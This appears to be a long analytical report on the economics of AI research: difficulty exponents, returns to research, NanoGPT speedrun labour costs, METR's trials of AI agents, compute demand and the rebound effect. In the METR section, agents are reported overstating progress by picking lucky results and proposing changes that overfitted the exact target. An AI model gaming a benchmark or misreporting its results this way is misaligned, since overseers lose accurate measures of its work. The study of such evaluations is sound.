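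*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. It starts with the common view that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have solved its problems with large training runs, used the ideas it had accumulated in the meantime, and then trained bigger models with chips it already had. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another very large run, which outsiders think takes three to four months. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to be more convincing.

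A backlog of unused discoveries can produce a sharp break even if research never speeds up. If a company makes discoveries at a steady pace, uses none of them for two years, and then puts them all into models over the next nine months along with the new ones, its models gain 2.75 years of progress in 0.75 years, which is 3.7 times the pace of its research. For OpenAI, nine months at the new rate lowered loss by about 0.12. To explain all of that, each of the 2.75 years of research would have to lower loss by about 0.043, twice the yearly rate before the break. This is plausible because the earlier rate doesn't include ideas that OpenAI had found but not yet used, but larger training runs could also explain part of the fall.

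Anthropic's curve partly supports this account. Its researchers also have help from strong AI systems, so if AI-assisted research were the main cause, Anthropic's loss should show a similar break. Its change is milder, which suggests that much of OpenAI's break reflects OpenAI's own slow years. A cause the two companies share, such as more chips or help from AI, could still explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster.

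Resumed scaling and a backlog therefore seem the most likely main causes, though AI assistance may also have contributed. The next few models should provide better evidence, because the effect of a backlog should fade within a year or so as it runs out, while the effect of AI assistance should persist or grow. thezvi notes that an unreleased OpenAI model already has a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2, but one more model isn't enough to decide between these explanations, especially if it also used more compute.

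The causes have different effects on the compute needed for an improvement. If OpenAI simply trained larger models, the compute needed for a fixed loss may have fallen no faster than before. If it used a backlog of earlier improvements, that compute fell quickly, but the company had already used the research compute to find them in earlier years. The next improvement took less compute to find only if research became more productive.

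### The missing research compute

None of these records shows how much compute researchers used to find the gains. The 22,000-fold improvement from 2012 to 2023 is equivalent to about 1,000 compounding steps of 1%. To calculate how much compute it took to find each step, one would need to know the compute used in all the experiments at hundreds of companies and universities, including the failed ones that nobody published.

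The same efficiency curve can result from very different amounts of research compute per improvement. Suppose efficiency rises 2.7-fold every year, or by about 100 steps of 1%. If developers use the same amount of research compute each year, the compute used per step stays constant, but if they quadruple that amount every year, the compute used per step also quadruples.

A chart with training compute on its axis wouldn't solve this, because it would include only the final runs, not the experiments, tuning and failed runs that took most of the compute for Olmo 3. Also, if an idea from 2024 first appears in a model from 2026, dividing the gains of 2026 by the research compute of 2026 makes those gains seem to have taken less compute than they did.

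## Why further gains tend to cost more

People who improve a technology usually find the easy improvements first. If the remaining ones are harder to find, each further 1% gain takes more trials, even when the search method and the tests are as good as before.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for this in 1995, and researchers now apply versions of it to AI. In its simplest form it is

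growth of A = R × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, its growth is the proportional gain per year, R is the research effort per year, and β is the difficulty exponent. (Earlier formulas used β for other constants.) Dividing effort by growth gives the effort for each proportional gain:

R ÷ growth of A = A^β

If the invented developer starts at $250 for each 1%, and A starts at 1, the cost changes as follows:

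| β | Cost of 1% after A doubles | Increase after A rises 22,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $250 | none |
| 0.5 | $354 | 148-fold |
| 1 | $500 | 22,000-fold |

The last column uses the estimated total gain in language modelling from 2012 to 2023. Over that range, even a β of 0.5 means that each gain requires far more compute. β can also be negative if earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

Effort in this equation means hours or trials, and compute can change differently. When A doubles, training to a fixed level of ability takes half the compute. With a β of 0.5, a developer would then run 41% more trials for each gain but use 29% less compute in total. Whether progress can sustain itself depends partly on this balance.

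### Research productivity in the US economy

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which compared research effort with its results in several fields. For the US economy as a whole, they measured results by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and machines don't explain. It grew by an average of 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. They measured effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the typical pay of highly educated men. Their central estimate of β was 3.1, which means that each time productivity doubles, a further 1% gain takes 8.6 times as much research.

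Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed these data with a longer version of the equation:

growth of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

The variable I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the speed, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues had assumed that λ was 1.

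Productivity and research effort both rose so steadily that it is hard to separate their effects. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating β and λ separately. Their own estimate of β was 5.4, with a standard error of 2.5. They couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. So the value of 3.1 depends on the assumption that Bloom and colleagues measured the right input and that it drives productivity.

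The ratio r = λ ÷ β is easier to estimate, because in steady growth it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. For the US economy it is about 0.25 to 0.3. After A doubles, research input has to be 2^(1/r) times as large to keep progress at the same pace.

### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues then estimated r for five kinds of software. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test changes on a shared network of computers. The team used the number of tests per day as the input and converted 255 chess ratings into efficiency. They estimated β at 0.48 and λ at 0.39, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08. By these figures, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31%.

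The estimate of r depends heavily on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. The full statistical model gives 0.83, because simple division works badly when λ is small. The model may be wrong too, since developers might run more tests when progress looks promising. Some of the apparent effect of testing on progress would then be an effect of progress on testing.

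| Software | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Input needed to keep the same pace after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.3 times |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.5 times |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 1.2 times |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.9 times |

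The other four estimates are much weaker. For each, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the total efficiency gain over a long period, and they used the number of people publishing papers in the field as the input. They combined these with initial assumptions about the likely values of β and λ. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals, and the one for linear programming runs from a 25% increase in input to a 17-fold increase.

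The initial assumptions also excluded values of β at or below zero, so these four results can't count as evidence that progress gets harder. Only the Stockfish estimate provides such evidence. Measuring research input by the number of authors may also understate how hard AI progress is. Erdil and colleagues point out that growth in compute for experiments may have contributed to software progress. If total input grew faster than the number of authors, r is lower than the table suggests and the resources needed for further gains rise faster.

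### What the NanoGPT records cost

For AI training itself, the most detailed evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest where the Muon optimizer originated. Contestants use eight H100 chips, and each record builds on the last. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. In July 2026, METR estimated how much human labour this had taken:

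| Period | Training time | Labour | Labour per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about record 19 | 45 to about 3 minutes | about $50,000 | about $200 |
| Later records | about 3 to 1.4 minutes | about $200,000 | about $2,500 |

If the research equation had to explain the whole difference between the two periods, β would be between 1.4 and 1.5, which would mean a steep rise in difficulty. But most of the early contestants were catching up with techniques that other researchers had already developed, and the estimate leaves out the labour that went into developing them. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe one early record that achieved a 32% speedup by combining two known techniques, and another that achieved 30% by adopting a ready-made attention library.

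METR had earlier sorted the records up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention (Muon), compared with a third of the later ones. An imported idea took about two hours of labour per 1% improvement, and an invention took about eight times as much. So the rise in cost from $200 to $2,500 seems to come mainly from running out of ideas to import. A developer who has caught up with the field still faces that increase.

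Among the later records, the labour needed for a 1% gain didn't clearly rise. It was about the same when training took 3 minutes as when it took 1.5. Since A doubled over this range, constant labour per 1% gain implies a β of about zero. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

### How weak the labour estimate is

METR interviewed two contestants who had set 25 of the 82 records between them, and asked about six of those records in detail. Those six records took about 142 hours of work and brought a total speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. One change took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%, so the labour per 1% ranged from about 4 hours to 53.

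For the remaining records, METR had a language model read the code changes and discussions and estimate the hours of research, programming and experiments. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. They were consistent when METR asked about the same record in two different ways, but they agreed poorly with the contestants' own estimates. One contestant had spent about 40 hours reading and experimenting before making a small change, for which the model estimated 7 hours. Across the six records, the model's total was 37% too low, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.62). The result was 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

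The estimate leaves out some of the time people spent. One contestant had spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. That is more than the average of 24 hours that the two contestants reported for the six records. The estimate also leaves out the work of people who tried but never set a record.

The evidence for a constant cost is weak because the estimates are noisy. With a β of 0.5, the cost per 1% would have risen by only 41% as training time halved, and the noise could easily hide a rise of that size. The contestants described two effects that roughly cancelled out. Their tools and intuition improved over time, but good ideas became scarcer. If these improvements stop making up for the scarcity, the cost will start to rise.

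The size of the total gain depends on the measure. Whitfill estimates a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware since the original GPT-2 of 2019, the model that NanoGPT imitates, while Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a cost reduction of about 75-fold. Both find that the number of arithmetic operations fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which means that much of the speedup came from using the chips better.

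### What agents achieved for $10,000

METR also gave the problem to AI agents. Six language models each started from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026, and tried to beat it. Each had 32 H100 chips and a budget of up to $10,000 over five days to cover both its tokens and its experiments. In most runs, 70 to 90% of the money was spent on experiments.

The agents had selected lucky results, which made their own scores overstate their progress, so METR retested their solutions more than 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real improvement. The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had real gains of about 1.5% and 1%.

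The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.8's ideas good enough to accept. GPT-5.5's logs showed that loading the data took too long, so it rewrote that part of the program, for a gain of about 0.4%. Opus 4.8 shortened the training schedule and gave the final stage a larger share of it, for a gain of 0.6 to 0.8%. The maintainer rejected changes that fitted the exact target too closely, such as freezing part of the model once its loss was within 0.001 of the target. Much of the agents' work was adjusting settings, and GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants.

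To compare agents with people, METR introduced the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget, the agent gets further, and with a larger one, the person does. At $2,500 of human labour per 1%, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. It depends strongly on the uncertain labour estimate:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
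|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 means it had gained about 1.3% after spending that much. If it used its full budget, the remaining $6,700 added only 0.1 to 0.2 points, which works out to more than $30,000 per point.

The agents also used far more compute than the contestants. The two contestants METR interviewed each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, or roughly $170 per 1% gain if their other records brought similar gains. Opus 4.8's experiments probably cost around $5,000 per 1% gain, about 30 times as much. One contestant also used a free chip, which makes the gap look larger than it was, and METR thinks its own setup was inefficient because the agents always had 32 chips available. But METR expects that cheaper experiments would do little to raise the largest speedup an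 agent can reach.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty had already proposed an explanation for such plateaus. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while a person picks more slowly but can reach the whole tree. In slightly different notation, their formula is

share of apples left = h × e^(−p×x − a×y) + (1 − h) × e^(−p×x)

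- h is the share of apples within the agent's reach.
- x and y are the amounts spent on people and on agents.
- p and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples for each dollar.

Suppose nobody has worked on a problem yet, and an agent can find 30% of the possible improvements. Each equal amount of spending on the agent then brings less than the one before:

| Spending on the agent (a × y) | Improvements left | Gain from the last step |
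|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | |
| 1 | 81% | 19 points |
| 2 | 74% | 7 points |
| 3 | 71% | 3 points |

70% of the improvements remain however much the developer spends on the agent. A developer should therefore use the agent first and switch to people once a dollar spent on either brings the same gain. Running the agent a second time won't double the result. A better model raises h and opens up a new set of improvements, so progress by agents should come in jumps.

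In this model, each dollar spent on human work removes the same proportion of what is left. If what is left stands for training time, the cost of each 1% gain from human work stays constant, so β is zero. The model can explain why agents in the speedrun plateaued while people kept making gains at a steady cost, but not why human research would get harder over time, as it seems to have done in Stockfish.

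How far agents can reach is also uncertain. Cunningham and Shetty put the reach of agents in March 2026 at about one week of professional work in one passage, and at about a month in another. They expect it to vary by problem, with agents doing well at improving prompts and scaffolds, where tests take little compute, and worse at pre-training, where testing whether a change works at full scale takes long and expensive runs. Their formula also doesn't account for discoveries that make others possible. For example, after someone invents a new optimizer, an agent can tune its settings, so the invention adds to the improvements within agents' reach.

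### Whether AI has made discoveries more frequent

If agents could keep finding improvements with little compute, public records should show faster progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) looked for such a change around January 2026. Discoveries of security flaws had risen sharply. cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Mathematics had sped up somewhat, but none of seven series on the efficiency of algorithms showed a clear acceleration.

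In several of these series, progress seems to get harder with time. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13%, 9%, 13% and 0.6% faster in its releases from 2022 to 2025, while some earlier programs of this kind had roughly doubled in speed every year. Mathematicians lowered the exponent that describes the work needed to multiply very large matrices from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990. Six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only another 0.0024. Stockfish has kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, but its developers have needed more and more tests to do so.

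One AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23%, and AI systems contributed to five NanoGPT records. But these gains weren't unusually large for either contest. Cunningham and Rush find the lack of acceleration puzzling because researchers have reported many successes with AI-driven optimisation. They suggest that people may have spent much more on finding security flaws than on optimisation, or that language models may be better at finding flaws. Companies may also be keeping their best training methods secret. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

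### Newer models

METR's runs already lag behind the available models, since they didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Anthropic says Opus 5 needs an average of 26% fewer steps than Opus 4.8 for similar performance and wastes less effort on dead ends. Fewer steps would bring the same gains at a lower cost, but only new kinds of ideas would raise the plateau. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

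The strongest evidence against steeply rising costs is a METR investigation of Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further.

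Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even if progress is faster, each improvement may take more research effort than before, because Anthropic's total effort, including the compute for its agents and experiments, may have grown faster than its progress.

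## How fast demand for compute grows

AI developers divide their chips among training new models, running research experiments and serving users. OpenAI has published the most about how fast its total computing capacity has grown. Its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From these figures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's capacity rose about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. Power rose less than capacity because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

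### Training larger models

The compute for the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, last updated in November). At that rate, compute doubles about every five months. In 2024, Epoch AI put the growth at four- to fivefold a year.

Most of the growth comes from larger budgets. The cost of a leading training run has risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured rate.

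Part of the extra money pays for longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, leading developers will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

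The fivefold rate is less certain for recent models because leading developers publish little about their training. Not every new model follows the trend, either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included.

### Running experiments

Developers use most of their research compute on work that never becomes part of a released model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the stock exchange in January 2026, and had published most of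 their models. This allowed Denain and Wu to estimate what the final runs cost:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second takes about 1.1 million chip-hours if the chips average a quarter of that speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million.

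| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares resemble the 18% for Olmo 3. MiniMax's share fits the idea that companies behind the leaders might need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the company's share to about 12%, but this is too low because the calculation still counts the research behind them.

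The share of spending on a type of work can also differ from its share of computation, because chips often stand idle during research while developers debug a program or wait for the next run. Suppose final runs take 10% of the money and achieve 30% of the chips' top speed, while experiments take the other 90% and achieve 15%. The final runs then perform 18% of the operations.

Growth in research compute is harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. If each dollar also bought 1.49 times as much computing, research compute would have grown about 2.7-fold. That is slower than the growth in OpenAI's total compute, but one company's projection for one year is weak evidence of a trend.

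Agents have since added demand that hardly existed before. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of research compute used for running models that write code had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, but it can't have been above 1%, since the share would then have grown to more than 100%. Agents' token use inside the company rose only about 22-fold over the same period. The two figures could differ because the token count may include other departments, such as sales, and because a stronger model can use more compute per token.

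OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000. These figures are based on customer prices, so OpenAI's own cost is probably lower. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that this spending was doubling about every month. At that pace it would rise 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth has to slow soon.

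More agents may also mean more experiments, which accounted for most of the spending in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though OpenAI notes that its researchers also had more compute available. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of developers' research budgets goes to inference. Research therefore has the least certain growth rate of the three demands.

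### Serving users

The number of tokens that AI services process has grown about tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, an informal analysis from spring 2026. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and an outside estimate put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. The number of tokens that the world's chips could process with a fixed model has grown only about 3.4-fold a year.

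Compute use doesn't grow in proportion to the number of tokens, because the compute per token varies. If a provider moves its users to a model that needs a fifth of the compute per token, it can process twice as many tokens with 60% less compute. Many of Google's tokens belong to short summaries in its search engine, which may well come from small models. Agents raise the compute per token because they process very long prompts, but systems have also become more efficient at running them. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew only 2.6-fold.

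OpenAI's accounts provide another estimate. Research and users each took about half of its compute in 2025, but research took a larger share in 2024, so compute for users must have grown faster than the total. If research took 70% in 2024, for instance, compute for users grew 6.7-fold. Research compute grew 2.9-fold in that case, close to the 2.7-fold estimate from spending. Four- to sevenfold growth seems a better guess for the compute used by OpenAI's users than the tenfold growth in tokens.

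### The rebound effect

When a task takes less compute, people may do it more often. Economists call this the rebound effect, and its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price falls by a factor of f, use rises by a factor of f^ε. If the compute for each use has also fallen by a factor of f, total compute changes by a factor of

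f^ε ÷ f = f^(ε − 1)

Total compute therefore rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. This is what happens after a threefold fall in cost:

| Elasticity | Use | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as much | 42% less |
| 1 | 3 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times as much | 1.7 times as much |

Even at 0.5, extra use cancels more than a third of the 67% saving that would have occurred if use had stayed the same.

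The formula assumes that the price falls as far as the compute does, but compute is only part of the cost of most things. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute makes up the other two thirds, a threefold saving in compute lowers the cost per model only 1.8-fold. With an elasticity of 1.5, developers would then train 2.4 times as many models, and total compute would fall by about 20% instead of rising.

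The economist William Stanley Jevons described the effect in *The Coal Question* (1865). Better steam engines needed less coal for the same work, yet Britain burned more coal than before because engines became worth using in many more places. Jevons's figures for Scottish ironmaking show that the coal needed for a ton of iron fell to less than a third between 1830 and 1863, while total coal use rose tenfold, so iron output must have risen about 30-fold. If cheaper iron had been the only cause, the elasticity would have been at least 3. But railways, ships and machines would have needed more iron in 1863 than in 1830 even at the old price. So the case shows that use can grow faster than efficiency, but not how much of the growth the efficiency caused.

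In AI, something close to an experiment took place on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra, its strongest class of model. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The company would probably reassign chips freed by an efficiency gain just as quickly, because it pays for them either way. Total compute would therefore hardly change in the short run, as if the elasticity were about 1.

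This is limited evidence, because a security rule isn't a price cut and the figures cover a single week. They also can't show whether cheaper research would lead OpenAI to buy more chips, which matters more over several years.

Longer trends give a rough upper limit on the price elasticity of demand. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.7-fold, so the price of training to a given loss falls about fourfold a year. Leading developers use five times as much compute each year, and each unit achieves 2.7 times as much, so the useful amount rises 13.5-fold. If lower prices caused all of that rise, the elasticity would be about 1.9. The true value is probably lower, since budgets would have grown anyway, and it could be above or below 1. The three rates also come from partly different periods.

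### Lower prices, new abilities and investment

Growth in use can't by itself reveal the rebound effect. Suppose the price of a token falls threefold in a year in which use rises tenfold. Several explanations fit equally well:

| Elasticity | Growth from lower prices | Growth from everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 1 | 3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 1.5 | 5.2-fold | 1.9-fold |

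"Everything else" includes new abilities and investors' money. The real token figures are even harder to interpret, because providers changed their prices and the mix of models changed.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the rental price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, although more chips were in use than ever. If cheaper chips had been the main cause of the growth in use, the price should have fallen. Demand for chip-hours must have grown faster than supply, either because models could do new kinds of work or because more efficient models made more of the old kinds worthwhile.

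New abilities seem more likely than lower prices to have caused the recent growth in demand. Demand rose most for coding and other agents, and Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At the rate in Epoch AI's September estimate, 13-fold a year, the price of a given ability would have fallen 1.9-fold in that quarter. Lower prices alone could then explain the revenue growth only if the price elasticity of demand were about 2.9. Anthropic may also have taken customers from its competitors, which would raise its revenue without raising total demand. But OpenAI was growing fast too. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to more than $40 billion in the year to August.

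Investors can pay for more compute before customers do. In December 2025, Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion for the year and a loss of $5.2 billion, according to reports collected by Epoch AI. It spent $4.1 billion on training models, almost as much as its revenue. How long a company can spend more than it earns depends on what investors expect it to earn later. Cunningham and colleagues therefore model investment separately from efficiency. In their model, better AI raises revenue, revenue pays for more compute, and more compute makes the AI better. This loop can increase compute use even if algorithmic efficiency stays the same.

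### Chips, money and electricity

The leading developers have been growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the total computing power of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and that it tripled in 2025. Sales growth has slowed. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

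If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate of total sales to date will approach 2.5-fold too. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. Sales of 33 million in 2026 would multiply the total by 2.7, to 53 million, and in 2027 the total would grow 2.6-fold.

A company's compute can grow much faster than the world's total only until the company uses most of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of those chips at the end of 2025. If two companies with a combined share of 20% quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the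 third quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI, including chips and data centres, to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. To quadruple the computing power it adds each year while chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, the industry would have to increase spending about 2.7-fold a year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would then grow to about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

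The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. As of June, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings. But in an August study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

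A data centre that draws a gigawatt costs about $38 billion and takes about two years to build. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. Going from 1.9 gigawatts to 12 would cost about $380 billion at that price, and the cloud companies that own the data centres would have to pay most of it.

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026, it projected that this would rise to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, an increase of about 16% a year. Compute can grow faster than electricity use because chips become more efficient. At OpenAI, computing capacity per watt rose by about a third a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, it would be about four times as high after five years.

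If all AI chips draw about as much power for their capacity as OpenAI's, they used very roughly 100 terawatt-hours in 2025. AI compute could grow about 1.9-fold a year until 2030 if AI takes the entire projected increase and efficiency keeps improving at OpenAI's rate. If compute tripled every year instead, AI would need more than 5,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, more electricity than the United States now uses for all purposes.

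## Whether the savings outrun the growth

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given test, but the next improvement takes more compute as ideas become scarcer and models get larger. A simple calculation with rounded rates, meant only as an illustration, shows when one effect outweighs the other.

### Two kinds of test

The compute for each 1% gain is

number of trials × compute per trial

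The number of trials rises in proportion to A^β, where A is algorithmic efficiency and β is the difficulty exponent. Compute per trial depends on the kind of test. Some developers train a model to the same level in every trial, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, so compute per trial falls as 1 ÷ A. Others give each trial a fixed share of the compute for their largest model, such as a thousandth, so compute per trial rises as fast as training compute.

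Suppose A grows threefold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, close to the rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Before any savings from better search or reuse, the compute for a 1% gain changes by these factors every year:

| Kind of test | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target (3^β ÷ 3) | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Fixed share of the largest run (3^β × 4.5) | 4.5 | 7.8 | 13.5 |

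With a fixed target, the compute per gain falls threefold a year if β is 0 and stays the same if β is 1, so it doesn't rise even if search and reuse save nothing. With a fixed share, search and reuse have to save 78% every year if β is 0, and 93% if β is 1, to keep the compute per gain constant. Over three years, the savings would have to multiply to 91-fold if β is 0 and about 2,500-fold if β is 1.

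Fixed targets suit work on kernels, scaffolds and small models. For changes to the pre-training of the largest models, a gain at one small size may not hold at larger sizes, so at least some tests have to grow with the model. Those tests soon account for most of the total compute. In the earlier example of screening 100 ideas, the small first round used 0.1 of a full run's compute and the larger second round used 0.5. If the second round grew 4.5-fold in a year and the first stayed the same size, the total would still rise 3.9-fold.

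### One-off savings

EvoAlloc needed 59 to 82% fewer full tests than ShinkaEvolve, a 2.4- to 5.6-fold reduction. If all of it carried over to large training runs, it would offset growth in compute per gain for 7 to 14 months at 4.5-fold a year, or for 4 to 8 months at 13.5-fold a year. Compute per gain would then return to its old level and keep rising.

Adopting such a method reduces a developer's compute use per improvement only once. EvoAlloc and most of the other search methods have been compared with an alternative at only one point in time, so the results can't be used to calculate a yearly rate of savings. Multiplying the savings of several methods would also overstate the total, because methods that each avoid bad candidates will often avoid the same ones. A stock of lessons or programs could bring new savings every year, but only if it became more useful faster than its contents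 went out of date.

Better language models might provide a new saving with each generation, but in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, each saving lasts only until agents have found the improvements within their reach.

Actual spending gives a rough check on the table. OpenAI's research compute grew an estimated 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025. If its efficiency rose at a steady rate, the compute per 1% gain also rose about 2.7-fold, which is between the table's results for a fixed target and a fixed share. This is weak evidence of how much compute improvements require, because a company with more chips will run more experiments even if it doesn't need all of them.

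### When AI does the research

The calculation treats the growth of A as given, but cheaper AI could speed up research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue that once AI can do all AI research, progress might keep accelerating without more chips.

The argument depends on r, the return to research, which determines how much research input has to grow after A doubles. If running AI becomes more efficient along with training it, the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, this exceeds the required growth, and progress speeds up. The estimates of r by Erdil and colleagues fall on both sides of 1 and include 1.44 for computer vision and 0.83 for Stockfish.

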